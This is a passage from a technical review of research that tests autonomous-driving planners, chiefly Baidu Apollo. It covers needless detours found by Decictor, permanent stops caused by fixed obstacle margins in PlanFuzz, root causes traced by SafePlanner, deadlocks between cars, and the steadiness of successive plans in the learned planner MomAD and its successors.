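|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 9.4 | 3.9 | 41% | 3.0 |
| Right turn | 11.9 | 8.6 | 72% | 5.1 |
| Lane following | 9.0 | 9.0 | 100% | 4.4 |
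| U-turn | 15.7 | 6.7 | 43% | 7.2 |
| Fifth scene | 12.1 | 9.4 | 78% | 10.5 |
| Sixth scene | 5.8 | 1.1 | 19% | 5.2 |
| All six | 63.9 | 38.7 | 61% | 35.4 |

Random changes produced 35.4 flagged runs, of which 20.9 (59%) were confirmed. The share was almost the same for the guided search, so guidance led to more non-optimal decisions but not clearer ones. Nearly all of the guided search's advantage comes from the first four scenes, where it flagged 46.0 runs, compared with 19.7 for random changes. In the last two scenes, random changes did almost as well.

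Tools that search for collisions rarely found detours of this kind. The team adapted several of them to the same simulator, and in the first four scenes three of these tools produced 3.3, 5.2 and 10.4 flagged runs. Only 34% to 53% of their changes left the old path drivable. The comparison is a little unfair because these tools were built to cause crashes, but it suggests that a developer who tests only for safety will overlook most decisions that are safe but poor.

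### How often Apollo left a good path

The totals depend on how long the search runs, and the guided search was still finding new cases when its time ran out, so a rate per tested scene is easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues report that creating, simulating and checking one scene took 77.58 seconds on average. If each of the six scene types had the full four hours, the guided search tested roughly 186 scenes of each type, or 1,114 in total.

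On this assumption, Apollo took a clearly different path in about 6% of the tested scenes (63.9 of 1,114), and all the authors judged the decision non-optimal in about 3.5%. Random changes took 73.34 seconds per scene, which gives about 1,178 scenes and corresponding rates of about 3% and 1.8%.

The figures for random changes are a better guide to how fragile the planner is, because that search did not select scenes in which Apollo's planning was already unstable. They still can't be read as a rate per trip. The program deliberately places objects near the ego vehicle, and several can build up in one scene over successive rounds, whereas an ordinary junction seldom has a cone at each edge of the exit lane. The rates also count every flagged run as equally bad, although the overlap measures how different the new path is, not how much slower or less comfortable it is.

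### Six causes

The team examined the non-optimal runs and sorted them by their probable cause.

| Probable cause | Share of cases | Also found with random harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the effect of static obstacles at the lane's edges | 29% | yes |
| Misjudging the space between parallel obstacles | 28% | yes |
| Misreading the intentions of another vehicle | 15% | no |
| Too much caution about vehicles behind | 12% | yes |
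| Keeping too far away from static obstacles | 10% | yes |
| Treating a moving vehicle as stationary | 6% | no |

The tools that search for collisions found only one of the six, the excessive caution about vehicles behind. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which also tests Apollo 7.0, gives some independent evidence that such vehicles affect the planner. It estimates how strongly each surrounding vehicle influences the ego vehicle. In one scene, the two vehicles behind the ego vehicle had estimated influences of 0.61 and 0.15. In another, a vehicle in the opposite lane had almost no influence. Some influence from behind is appropriate, since a car that is about to change lanes has to watch for traffic approaching in the new lane.

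The first three causes that involve fixed objects (obstacles at the lane's edges, gaps between obstacles, and excessive distance) make up about two thirds of the cases. They are also the hardest to justify, because the simulator gave Apollo the objects' exact positions and the objects would not move.

The two-cone scene, one of two case studies in *Decictor*, belongs to this group. The paper describes Apollo's detour through the adjacent lane as riskier in real traffic. The earlier version of the paper gives an example with five static obstacles, none of them on the best path. Apollo still steered around them and changed lanes four times on the way.

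In the other case study, the program added a slow-moving vehicle far ahead on the ego vehicle's path. Apollo treated the vehicle as stationary, gave up its lane change and took a less efficient path. The replay confirmed that the original path was free, because the other vehicle had moved on by the time the ego vehicle would have reached that spot.

Calling this decision non-optimal relies on hindsight. The replay shows that the path turned out to be free, but the planner had to decide before it could know this. A careful human driver who saw a vehicle barely moving in the target lane might also hold back. The same problem affects the cases in which Apollo misread another vehicle's intentions. In one of them, Apollo expected a slow vehicle to change lanes, but it didn't, and it never crossed the best path. The two causes that depend on another vehicle's future movement account for 21% of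 the cases, and some of these may be faults in Apollo's prediction module rather than its planner.

### Where in Apollo the decisions go wrong

In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Apollo misjudged an obstacle, a gap or another driver, and ruled out a path that was open. None of the six causes was a kinked path or an optimiser stuck in a local minimum, the two weaknesses they attribute to path planners in their discussion of earlier work.

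This agrees with how Apollo's planner works. Kim and colleagues describe its lowest layer as a series of tasks called "deciders" and "optimisers". Deciders determine things such as which space the car may use, and optimisers then improve the trajectory. If a decider has already excluded the lane with the cones, a better optimiser will not make that lane available again.

The path planner that Zhang and colleagues developed for Apollo may explain the case with the slow vehicle. It considers static and slow-moving obstacles when it marks out the corridor, and leaves fast ones to a later step that sets the car's speed. A vehicle that is just pulling away may therefore count as an obstacle at its current position, even if it will be gone in a few seconds. If version 7.0 kept this rule, Apollo's mistake came from a deliberate simplification, and a better forecast of the vehicle's movement might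 not have changed the path.

The simplification lets the planner find a path without accounting for time. The corridor search covers up to 160 metres of road and must finish within a fraction of a second.

A misjudged obstacle can still cause a discontinuity in which the chosen path jumps to another lane when a cone appears. Because the misjudgment causes the jump, a more accurate estimate of the free space might prevent it, but smoother paths would not.

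The six causes are interpretations of Apollo's behavior, and Cheng and colleagues call them potential root causes. A wrong decision about a gap could come from an excessive safety margin, a coarse search or an error in the car's assumed width. Other researchers found a safety-margin flaw in older Apollo code that would cause similar refusals to drive through a gap.

A stronger way to establish a cause is to fix the suspected fault and run the test again. Kim and colleagues did this for a different class of faults. They used Apollo's internal messages to trace 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 root causes. When they patched four of these causes, the corresponding problems disappeared without apparent side effects.

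### Reasons for caution

The study's researchers approved the seed scenes and also judged which decisions were non-optimal. They reviewed the flagged runs independently and counted only those on which everyone agreed. This guards against one person's eccentric view, but they all had an interest in the tool finding faults. Outside judges who compared two paths without knowing which was Apollo's would provide better evidence.

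A run was confirmed only if every author agreed, so an unconfirmed run was not necessarily a good decision, because at least one author was unsure. The true number of non-optimal decisions is therefore probably between the confirmed total of 38.7 and the flagged total of 63.9. The gap matters most in the sixth scene, where the authors confirmed only 1.1 of 5.8 flagged runs. Some of the rest may be switches between two paths of about equal quality, which leaves the passenger no worse off. In lane following, the authors confirmed every flagged run, perhaps because it is easy to see that leaving a clear lane is unnecessary.

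The numbers also depend on the threshold of 0.6, which the team chose by experiment. A threshold of 0.5 would require two paths of equal length to share only two thirds of their cells, and the run with an overlap of 0.54 would pass. A stricter threshold would flag more runs, and the authors would have to reject more of them. Human confirmation makes the second total less sensitive to the threshold, but it can't recover runs that the program didn't flag.

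Apollo can also behave differently when it drives the same scene twice. Suppose it strays from its usual path in 1% of runs for reasons unrelated to the scene. In 1,114 tests, the program would flag about 11 runs for this reason alone and wrongly attribute each one to a cone or car. Repeating the experiment ten times makes the averages more stable but doesn't remove these false positives from them. Driving each unchanged seed scene a few hundred times would show how many to expect.

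These weaknesses cast more doubt on the rates than on the basic finding. A few clear examples are enough to show that Apollo 7.0 was not robust in the sense defined above, and the case with the cones is hard to dismiss. It is much less certain how common such decisions are and whether they still occur.

### Later work on Apollo

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a newer version of Apollo. The closest later studies mostly used old software. Kim and colleagues tested version 7.0.0 in 2026, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the version packaged with a testing tool from 2023. One reason is that testing tools depend on a particular simulator and version, and several had to be rebuilt after LGSVL, a simulator that many researchers had used with Apollo, was discontinued.

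Kim and colleagues independently tested the same planner, but for different failures. They identified 80 possible transitions between the driving situations that Apollo distinguishes, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights, and combined those that their simulator supported with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles. Of 20,635 tests, 520 (2.5%) ended in a collision, a car that stopped moving, or an incomplete trip. A needless detour that reaches the destination does not count as any of these failures, so the results neither confirm nor contradict *Decictor*.

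A count of failures can greatly overstate the number of faults. The 520 hazardous behaviours included only 156 distinct cases, which were traced to the 15 causes. The flagged runs in *Decictor* probably contain similar repetition, because the search keeps adding objects to the same few surviving scenes, so 64 flagged runs may reflect only a handful of errors in the code.

Baidu's current robotaxis do not necessarily make the same detours. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for the driving software used in Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis. The software's steering, throttle and brake commands move the simulated car, and the simulator then generates the next sensor data. In its demonstrations, the same approach to an intersection is followed by a left turn, a right turn or driving straight on. A simulator of this kind could run the cone test on current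 software, including perception, and would show whether realistic sensor data make the detours more or less common.

A comparison across different designs would be even more informative, since *Decictor* tested only one planner, a traditional one. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a platform that connects 12 driving systems to five testing methods through a common interface. The systems include modular designs, end-to-end networks and models that process both images and language. In one early demonstration, an image-and-language model stood still for a long time because it had mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. The researchers planned systematic experiments across the systems but had not yet run them.

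### The same idea in household robots

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues, a team that includes two of the researchers behind *Decictor*, extended the idea to robots that look for objects in simulated homes. The robots' planners are neural networks that choose one step at a time, such as moving ahead or turning left. The tests rest on four changes that should never make a trip shorter:

- sending the robot towards a different object first
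- replacing one of its actions with an unrelated one
- making the goal stricter, for example by narrowing the camera's field of view
- changing the lighting or the furniture's materials

In one test, a robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it had to go towards another goal first. In another, dimmer light cut the route to a bed from 149 steps to 44, apparently because the bed stood out better from its surroundings. Averaged across four planners and all four changes, the trip became shorter in 31.9% of the tests.

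This figure isn't comparable to the 6% estimated for Apollo, because Wu and colleagues count any reduction in the number of steps, whereas *Decictor* requires a substantially different path. Random variation also affects their count more. If a robot's route lengths varied at random and the lighting had no effect, the second trip would be shorter than the first about half the time.

Each shorter trip after a change of lighting proves that the robot could have taken a better route before, because the walls and furniture had not moved. The robot's original decision may still have been reasonable, since it has to search for an object whose position it does not know, and even a sensible search sometimes begins in the wrong room.

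## Tests that add roadside objects until a planner stops or detours

The tests in *Decictor* revealed needless detours, but the researchers had to infer the causes from the way Apollo drove. PlanFuzz, an older tool that Wan and colleagues published in 2022, links similar decisions to particular lines of code. The software they tested is now old, but its faults still show how a planner can treat an empty lane as blocked. In the clearest case, moving two roadside objects by one centimetre each determines whether the car drives on or stops permanently.

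### Objects that should not stop the car

A test for needless caution has to leave proper caution alone. If a box stands in the middle of a single-lane road, the car ought to stop. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote planning invariants. Each of these rules names a driving situation, limits where added objects may be, and states what the car should keep doing while the objects stay within those limits. For following a lane, the rule is

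$$\text{all added objects are harmless} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car does not stop}$$

"Harmless" means something different for each type of object:

- A static object, such as a box or a parked bicycle, lies wholly outside the lanes that the car plans to use.
- A vehicle follows the car at a safe distance and no faster than the car, or stays in a lane that the car doesn't need.
- A pedestrian stays off the road and is not heading towards it.

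These limits come from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. They are easier to check than the condition in *Decictor*, which requires replaying the car's old path, but they are cruder. An object one centimetre outside a narrow lane counts as harmless even if the car would pass within 30 centimetres of it. So does a pedestrian standing beside a crossing, although many drivers would slow down there. The limits are therefore more convincing when the car stops permanently than when it only brakes.

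PlanFuzz creates an object at random, then moves it to a place the rules allow. It gives the planner the object's exact position and size, so perception errors can't cause the stop.

### Measuring the distance to a wrong decision

The planner's output is usually just "go" or "stop", which gives a search no sign that it is getting closer to a fault. PlanFuzz gets a finer signal from the code. Before the test, it finds the comparisons that the stop decision depends on, such as whether the free width is less than the car's width. During the test, it records how far apart the two numbers are. In simplified form, the score is

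$$D = \sum_p c_p\, d_p$$

where *c_p* counts the decision steps between comparison *p* and the stop. The value of *d_p* is the current difference between the two numbers, divided by the largest difference so far in the search. Comparisons that affect the stop only indirectly get a lower weight.

Suppose the largest difference so far between the free width and the car's width is 0.59 metres. A scene where the difference is 0.19 metres gives *d_p* = 0.32, and one where it is 0.04 metres gives 0.07. The car drives on in both scenes, but the search keeps the second because it is closer to the threshold.

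With this guidance, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds for random sampling under the same rules. A general-purpose tool without the rules or the score found no flaws in 24 hours. The comparison used starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found flaws, so it measures speed but not how many flaws PlanFuzz misses.

### How an empty lane counted as blocked

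The main flaw is in the part of Apollo 5.0 that decides whether the car fits in its lane. The code works in three steps:

1. It takes the lane's left and right edges as the limits of the free space.
2. It adds a margin of 0.4 metres to the near side of each static object. If the margin reaches into the lane, the limit on that side moves inwards.
3. It compares the remaining width with the car's width, which is 2.11 metres by default. If the remaining width is smaller, the lane counts as blocked.

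Wan and colleagues give 2.7 metres as the minimum width of an urban lane. If an object stands just outside each edge of such a lane, the free width is

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ m} < 2.11 \text{ m}$$

The lane counts as blocked although nothing is in it, and on a single-lane road the car stops permanently.

Each number is reasonable by itself, but together they require 2.91 metres between the two objects, more than the full width of a lane the car is supposed to use. The program runs as written, so this is a design error.

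The objects' positions can vary continuously, but the comparison has only two results. If each object stands *x* metres outside its edge, and *x* is less than 0.4, the free width is 2.7 − 2(0.4 − *x*) metres. The car drives through when *x* is 0.11 and the free width is 2.12 metres, but stops when *x* is 0.10 and the free width is 2.10 metres.

This flip is much more serious than a switch between two equally good sides of an obstacle, because it determines whether the car arrives at all.

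The same 0.4-metre margin does not explain Apollo's detour around the two cones in *Decictor*. That lane was 3.5 metres wide, so two such margins would leave 2.7 metres, which is enough for the car. Either Apollo 7.0 used a margin of more than about 0.7 metres there, or a different check ruled out the lane.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, another open-source driving system. They started from 40 simulated drives in eight situations: following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lanes, using the oncoming lane to get around a blockage, three kinds of junction, and parking. They found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

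| Situation | System | Object that should not matter | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | static objects beside the lane | fixed margin of 0.4 m | permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | vehicle behind the car | target lane treated as wider than it is | no lane change |
| Passing a blocked lane | Apollo | object in front of the blocking vehicle | mistaken for a traffic queue | permanent stop |
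| Passing a blocked lane | Apollo | object off the road | error in calculating the blocked view | permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | pedestrian standing off the road | distance check too strict | permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | pedestrian leaving the junction | collision check too strict | emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | parked bicycle off the road | counted as waiting its turn | permanent stop |
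| Following a lane | Autoware | static objects beside the lane | fixed margin of 1.2 m | permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | vehicles moving in other lanes | margin around their paths too large | emergency stop |

Several of these flaws have the same structure as the main one. Before a lane change, Apollo treats a vehicle as being in the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. Half of a 3.5-metre lane is 1.75 metres, so the check extends 0.75 metres into the car's own lane. A vehicle 2.11 metres wide that follows in the middle of that lane comes within 2.45 metres of the target lane's centre and blocks the change. If both lanes are just 10 centimetres wider, the distance is 2.55 metres and the vehicle no longer blocks it. This flaw may be related to the excessive caution about vehicles behind the car that appeared in *Decictor*.

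At a stop sign, Apollo keeps a list of road users that arrived earlier and waits for them to leave. The list includes any vehicle or bicycle within 5 metres of a lane, so Apollo can wait indefinitely for a bicycle parked beside the road.

The traffic-queue check is sensible because a vehicle waiting behind something will probably move soon, and overtaking a queue through the oncoming lane would be dangerous. But the code treats whatever is in front of the blocking vehicle as if it will also move, so if both are permanently stationary, the car waits indefinitely.

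Of the nine flaws, only the error in calculating the blocked view looks like an ordinary programming mistake that a patch could fix. In the simplified code that Wan and colleagues print, the program does not reset a marker between objects, so it can greatly overestimate how much of the view an object blocks. The other eight flaws come from overcautious thresholds or assumptions, and loosening these could make the car less safe.

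The team also tested three of the flaws by running the complete driving software, including perception and control, in a simulator. Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes at the roadside and was still stopped half an hour later. In a separate test, a person drove a sensor-equipped car along a 3.5-metre-wide lane in a parking lot, with a box and a rubbish bin outside the lane. Autoware detected both objects in the recorded data and decided to stop in every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, although Autoware did not control the car in this test.

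These results don't show how often such stops happen in traffic, because PlanFuzz searches for object positions that cause them. The flaws differ in how much road they affect. Objects outside a lane more than 2.91 metres wide can't trigger Apollo's margin flaw. Autoware's two 1.2-metre margins leave only 1.1 metres of an ordinary 3.5-metre lane.

### The case for wide margins

The lead author, Ziwen Wan, said in an announcement from UC Irvine that it is logical for planners to be cautious, but they can be "overly conservative". Margins exist because perception misplaces objects and a car does not follow its planned path exactly, so simply shortening them would prevent needless stops but cause more collisions. A car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane has 0.295 metres to spare on each side. If perception's error in locating an object's edge is normally distributed with a standard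 deviation of 10 centimetres, a car meant to pass 0.4 metres from the object touches it about once in 32,000 passes. At 0.295 metres, it does so about once in 630 passes, or 50 times as often.

However, a slower car can use a smaller margin because it follows its path more accurately, has more time to measure the object again, and does less damage if it hits the object. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, but note that vehicle size and road conditions also matter, which makes a good rule hard to design.

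Such a rule could remove the flip. For example, suppose the margin is 0.1 metres plus 0.03 metres for every metre per second of speed. At 10 m/s, it equals Apollo's 0.4 metres. In a narrower gap, the car can slow down until the margin fits.

| Gap between the two objects | Speed with a fixed margin of 0.4 m | Speed with a margin that depends on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.92 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 2.90 m | 0 | 9.8 m/s |
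| 2.70 m | 0 | 6.5 m/s |
| 2.50 m | 0 | 3.2 m/s |
| 2.31 m | 0 | 0 |

The second rule still stops the car at a certain gap, but by then the permitted speed has fallen to zero. A small error in the object's position changes the speed slightly instead of reversing the decision.

Baidu has also worked on variable margins. *Parallel obstacle buffer system for path planning* (Zhu, 2023) describes a patented method that sets obstacle boundaries using a range of margins. Baidu applied for this patent in May 2020, before Wan and colleagues published their findings. A patent text from Baidu USA (2022) bases the space for passing an obstacle on the lane and the car's current speed and width. These documents show that Baidu had considered alternatives to a fixed margin, but not that its cars use them.

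### Newer failures in Apollo 7.0

Wan and colleagues confirmed that all the flaws they found in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. It is unclear from published tests whether Baidu fixed them later. The main newer evidence comes from January 2026 tests of version 7.0 by Kim and colleagues, using their tool SafePlanner. They added a single moving vehicle to each scene instead of roadside objects, so we can't tell from their results whether the older flaws remain. They did find that hard thresholds and faulty conditions still caused failures.

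Apollo runs different code for each of 14 driving situations, so SafePlanner focuses on the transitions between them. Kim and colleagues made 712 starting scenarios from the 30 transitions that the simulator supported. The search then varied another vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, guided by its distance from the car Apollo was driving and by how far that car strayed from its lane's centre and direction. Unlike PlanFuzz, SafePlanner runs the full driving software, so perception errors can contribute to a failure.

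The 520 hazardous runs fall into these groups:

| Type of cause | Number of causes | Hazardous runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation | 6 | 206 | unfinished turns at junctions, failed attempts to pass through the next lane |
| Settings and conditions that the team patched | 4 | 186 | failures after rerouting, a pull-over position that keeps changing |
| Missing functions | 4 | 74 | no way out of a lane behind a stopped vehicle near a junction |
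| Faulty design, not patched | 1 | 54 | failure to stop after an emergency signal |

The stop-sign deadlock, which accounts for 48 of the runs, shows how two reasonable rules can combine to leave a car permanently stopped. Apollo stops at a sign by placing an imaginary wall at the stop line, and only the code for stop signs can remove this wall. In the failed runs, the car was supposed to change lanes and then turn right at a stop sign. It could not change lanes, so the system planned a new route, which cleared its planning history and made it classify the situation again. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, so Apollo classified the situation as ordinary lane following and ran code that can't remove the wall.

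Another 50 runs involved a threshold much like PlanFuzz's. To change lanes, Apollo checks that the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. The limit is half the width of each lane plus 0.3 metres. With 3.5-metre lanes, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3.5) + 0.3 = 3.8 \text{ m}$$

In the case that Kim and colleagues analysed, the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart, 8 centimetres more than Apollo's check allowed. Apollo therefore did not recognise the next lane as one it could move into, and it gave no warning that the lane change was impossible. This failure did not require adding any object to the road.

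Too little caution also caused failures. In two runs, the car hit a stopped vehicle that it had detected reliably from about 20 metres away. Kim and colleagues calculate that it could have stopped in around 6.5 metres, but the optimiser gave too much weight to ride comfort, so the car never braked at full strength. Making Apollo less cautious overall would therefore be the wrong fix.

The four patches targeted the stop-sign deadlock, the lane-distance check, the changing pull-over position, and failures when edging past an obstacle. The lane-distance fix seems to have been incomplete, since a demonstration shows the patched car changing lanes, but too slowly to reach its destination in time. The team did not patch the optimisation faults because changing the optimiser could spoil driving that already worked.

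SafePlanner exercised only 63% of the decision branches in the measured code, so the list of 15 causes is unlikely to be complete. Because of a single speed setting, the code for creeping into a junction before a right turn never ran.

### Obstacles placed against a single algorithm

*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the A* planning algorithm outside a full driving system. The researchers' program tries one obstacle at each point along the planned path and keeps the position that lengthens the route most. In a simulated warehouse, the added obstacle delayed a wheeled robot by 36% on average. For a four-legged robot on three small courses, the average delay was 86% in a tunnel, 10% at a T-shaped wall and less than 2% at a turn.

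The obstacle lay on the robot's path, so a detour was correct, and A* still finds the optimal path that remains on its map. These delays therefore mostly reflect how good the next-best route is and don't show that A* made bad decisions. In some runs, the obstacle appeared after the robot had set out, so the robot had to change a route that had been right when it started. Unlike in the tests with real boxes, the obstacle existed only on the robot's map.

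Optimisation-based planners can fail even when a good path remains. In 2020, Vemprala and Kapoor tested three versions of the two drone planners on a crowded map with a hostile second robot. With default settings, the share of trips completed without a collision fell from 84–98% to 10–16%. Nearly all the failures were collisions with fixed obstacles, not with the second robot. When the second robot instead moved in a random straight line, 90% of trips succeeded.

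When the team gave collisions a higher weight in the cost function, more trips succeeded despite the hostile robot, between 44% and 53%. A higher weight makes the planner prefer paths with more room without ruling out gaps below a fixed clearance. The downside of caution therefore depends partly on whether the designer writes it as a gradual penalty or a hard limit.

### Cars that wait for each other

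Caution can also bring traffic to a halt, even when every car behaves safely. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks, in which self-driving cars wait for each other in a circle. For example, one car waits for another to turn across its path, while the other waits for the first to go straight. The tool flags a deadlock when the cars have stood still for several seconds and their predicted paths conflict in such a circle.

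The team tested Roach, the learned planner discussed earlier, and OpenCDA, a modular system whose cars can communicate. On average, the search flagged 65.4 deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA. After watching the recordings, the researchers confirmed 46.4 for Roach and 48.2 for OpenCDA. They suggest that Roach cooperates better, but the confirmed counts are nearly equal. The experiment gives little reason to think that either a learned planner or communication between cars prevents deadlocks.

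At least one car company does not consider such tests urgent. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 studies on testing self-driving systems to 21 practitioners at the company. Only one of the studies, *STCLocker*, was about deadlocks, which the practitioners considered less critical than collisions and not a current priority. They said its method could become more relevant where many self-driving vehicles operate together.

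Their answer concerns cars that block each other, so we don't know how they would rank a car that stops for a box beside the road. The same ranking would still put most of the faults in this section low, because a stationary car has not hit anything. However, a car that brakes suddenly on a fast road can cause a crash, and one stuck on a single-lane road can hold up an ambulance.

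## Tests of learned planners: edited scenes and successive plans

The flaws that PlanFuzz found came from thresholds and conditions that an engineer can read in the code. A learned planner has no such readable rules, so researchers mostly judge it by the plans it produces. They check whether it overreacts, by changing its plan because of something that should not matter, or misses a reaction, by keeping its plan when something important has changed. The same planner can do both, for example by wavering between the two sides of a parked van and later running a stop sign.

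A test result means little unless we know how the planner should have responded. A planner that ignored its surroundings would pass every test for overreaction, and one that braked for everything would pass every test for missed braking. The car should pick one side of a parked van and keep to it when there is room on both, but it should change its plan at once when a pedestrian steps into the road. Much of the evidence on learned planners comes from measuring how much plans change, without separating these cases.

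### Measuring the change from one plan to the next

Researchers can look for overreaction without editing a scene, by comparing each plan with the one before it. Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, introduced a measure for this called trajectory prediction consistency, or TPC. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWorld-JEPA*, write it as an average distance in metres:

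$$\text{TPC} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \mathbf{p}_{n,k}-\mathbf{h}_{n,k}\rVert$$

Here **p** is the car's position in the new plan at future moment *k* in sample *n*, and **h** is the corresponding position in the previous plan. A lower value means steadier plans, and zero means the plan did not change.

The measure combines very different kinds of change. Suppose two plans both cover the same six time points, from 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead, and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second.

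| Change from the old plan to the new one | TPC | When it is proper |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a van on the other side, which moves two of the six points by 4 metres | 1.33 m | rarely, if the van has not moved |
| Following the same line 1 m/s more slowly | 1.75 m | often |
| Emergency stop at 5 m/s² | 8.96 m | when someone steps into the road |

When a planner unnecessarily switches the side on which it plans to pass, TPC changes less than it does for a slight speed adjustment. A justified emergency stop changes TPC almost seven times as much as the switch does. A planner can therefore have a low average TPC because it rarely changes plans unnecessarily or because it brakes too late.

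### How MomAD stays close to its last plan

Song, Jia and colleagues developed the measure to test MomAD, their own end-to-end planner. It builds on SparseDrive, an earlier planner that turns camera images into six candidate trajectories for each of three commands (left, right and straight on) and follows the candidate with the highest score. Near a tie, its choice can therefore flip from one plan to the next. MomAD adds a link to the past in four steps:

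1. It converts the new candidates and the previous plan to the same coordinates, because the car has moved in the meantime.
2. It measures how far each candidate is from the previous plan and picks the closest one.
3. It combines its internal description of that candidate with its descriptions of the previous moment's candidates.
4. It uses the result to generate a new set of candidates, and follows the one with the highest score.

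The distance in the second step is the Hausdorff distance. For two sets of points *A* and *B*, it is

$$d_H(A,B)=\max\Big(\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\lVert b-a\rVert\Big)$$

For each point on either trajectory, the program measures the distance to the nearest point on the other trajectory, then keeps the largest of these distances. If the last plan passed a van 2 metres to the left, a candidate that passes 1.7 metres to the left is about 0.3 metres from the last plan, and one that passes 2 metres to the right is about 4 metres from it.

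The fourth step still selects by score, so MomAD can switch from the side it previously chose. Unlike hysteresis, MomAD has no fixed margin, so its designers can't say in advance how much worse than an alternative the path it keeps may be.

The main tests used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. They were open-loop and compared each plan with the human driver's trajectory. The collision rate counts planned positions that overlap with another road user's recorded position, so no collision took place, even in simulation. Most of the drives go straight, so the team also made a subset of turns.

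| Scenes and planning horizon | TPC, SparseDrive | TPC, MomAD | Collisions, SparseDrive | Collisions, MomAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes, average over 1–3 s | 0.57 m | 0.54 m | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Turns, average over 1–3 s | 0.79 m | 0.63 m | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| All scenes, 6 s | 1.99 m | 1.61 m | 2.33% | 2.13% |
| Turns, 6 s | 2.90 m | 1.93 m | 2.57% | 2.31% |

MomAD's plans are clearly steadier on turns and over long horizons, but the evidence that they are safer is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in collisions on turns, whereas the results show a drop of 0.26 percentage points, about 10% of SparseDrive's rate. The turning subset has 17 scenes and 680 samples, so if each sample counts once, the difference is about two samples.

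Another experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that the improvement comes from the previous plan rather than from the extra network parts. When they kept those parts but supplied an empty history, TPC on turns was 0.81 metres, no better than SparseDrive's 0.79. With one previous moment in the history, it fell to 0.63 metres, and with two it was 0.66.

Successive nuScenes samples are half a second apart, but a planner on the road should produce at least ten plans a second. The test therefore can't detect a planner that switches sides and then switches back within half a second.

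The team also ran a closed-loop test on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The share of routes completed in time and without a violation rose from 16.7% with SparseDrive to 18.1% with MomAD, a difference of about three routes that could easily be due to chance. The larger gain in the abstract, a relative increase of 16.3%, matches a comparison with VAD, an older planner that outputs only one trajectory. VAD completed 15.0% of routes, and the version with MomAD's additions completed 17.4%. Part of that gain came from giving VAD several candidate trajectories, which raised its share to 15.9% without any memory.

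### When memory helps and when it misleads

Plans have become somewhat steadier since then, but not at the longest horizon. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to MomAD, appeared in August, and ActWorld-JEPA followed in November. ActWorld-JEPA predicts how the scene would develop if the car followed each candidate plan, and adjusts the plans' scores accordingly. The version tested on nuScenes was built on a trained MomAD, so some of its steadiness may come from MomAD.

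| Planner | TPC at 4 s | TPC at 5 s | TPC at 6 s | Collisions at 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 1.33 m | 1.66 m | 1.99 m | 2.33% |
| MomAD | 1.19 m | 1.45 m | 1.61 m | 2.13% |
| MomADv2 | 1.04 m | 1.32 m | 1.61 m | 2.03% |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 1.04 m | 1.31 m | 1.60 m | 2.03% |

These are again open-loop results on the whole validation set. At 6 seconds, MomADv2 had a slightly lower collision rate than MomAD but the same TPC, so collision rates can differ even when TPC does not.

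MomAD, the predecessor of MomADv2, draws on its previous candidates even when the navigation command has just changed from "straight on" to "left", so those candidates may favour the wrong manoeuvre. MomADv2 keeps the last four moments in memory but uses one only if it belongs to the same unbroken sequence as the current moment and had the same command. It matches each new candidate with the most similar old one and gives less weight to matches that are distant or old. If no stored moment qualifies, it plans from the current images alone. It stores its plans as they were before the memory adjusted them, so that adjustments don't build up from one plan to the next.

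To see which of these rules mattered, Song and colleagues changed only the memory and compared average collision rates over horizons of 1 to 6 seconds:

| Use of earlier plans | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| Simple merging with the current plan | 1.01% |
| Only plans with the same command | 0.89% |
| Also requiring an unbroken sequence | 0.83% |
| Also matching similar trajectories | 0.79% |
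| Complete method | 0.76% |

Simple merging did worse than no memory. A longer memory did not always help either. On another benchmark, the planner's score rose from 88.2 with one remembered moment to 89.9 with four, then fell to 87.7 with eight.

The selection rules handle changes of command better than changes in the scene. If a pedestrian steps out while the command is still "straight on", the rules can still select earlier plans to keep driving. The planner then has to give the current images more weight than those plans, and the open-loop test does not show whether it does so in time.

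### More candidates and less steady choices

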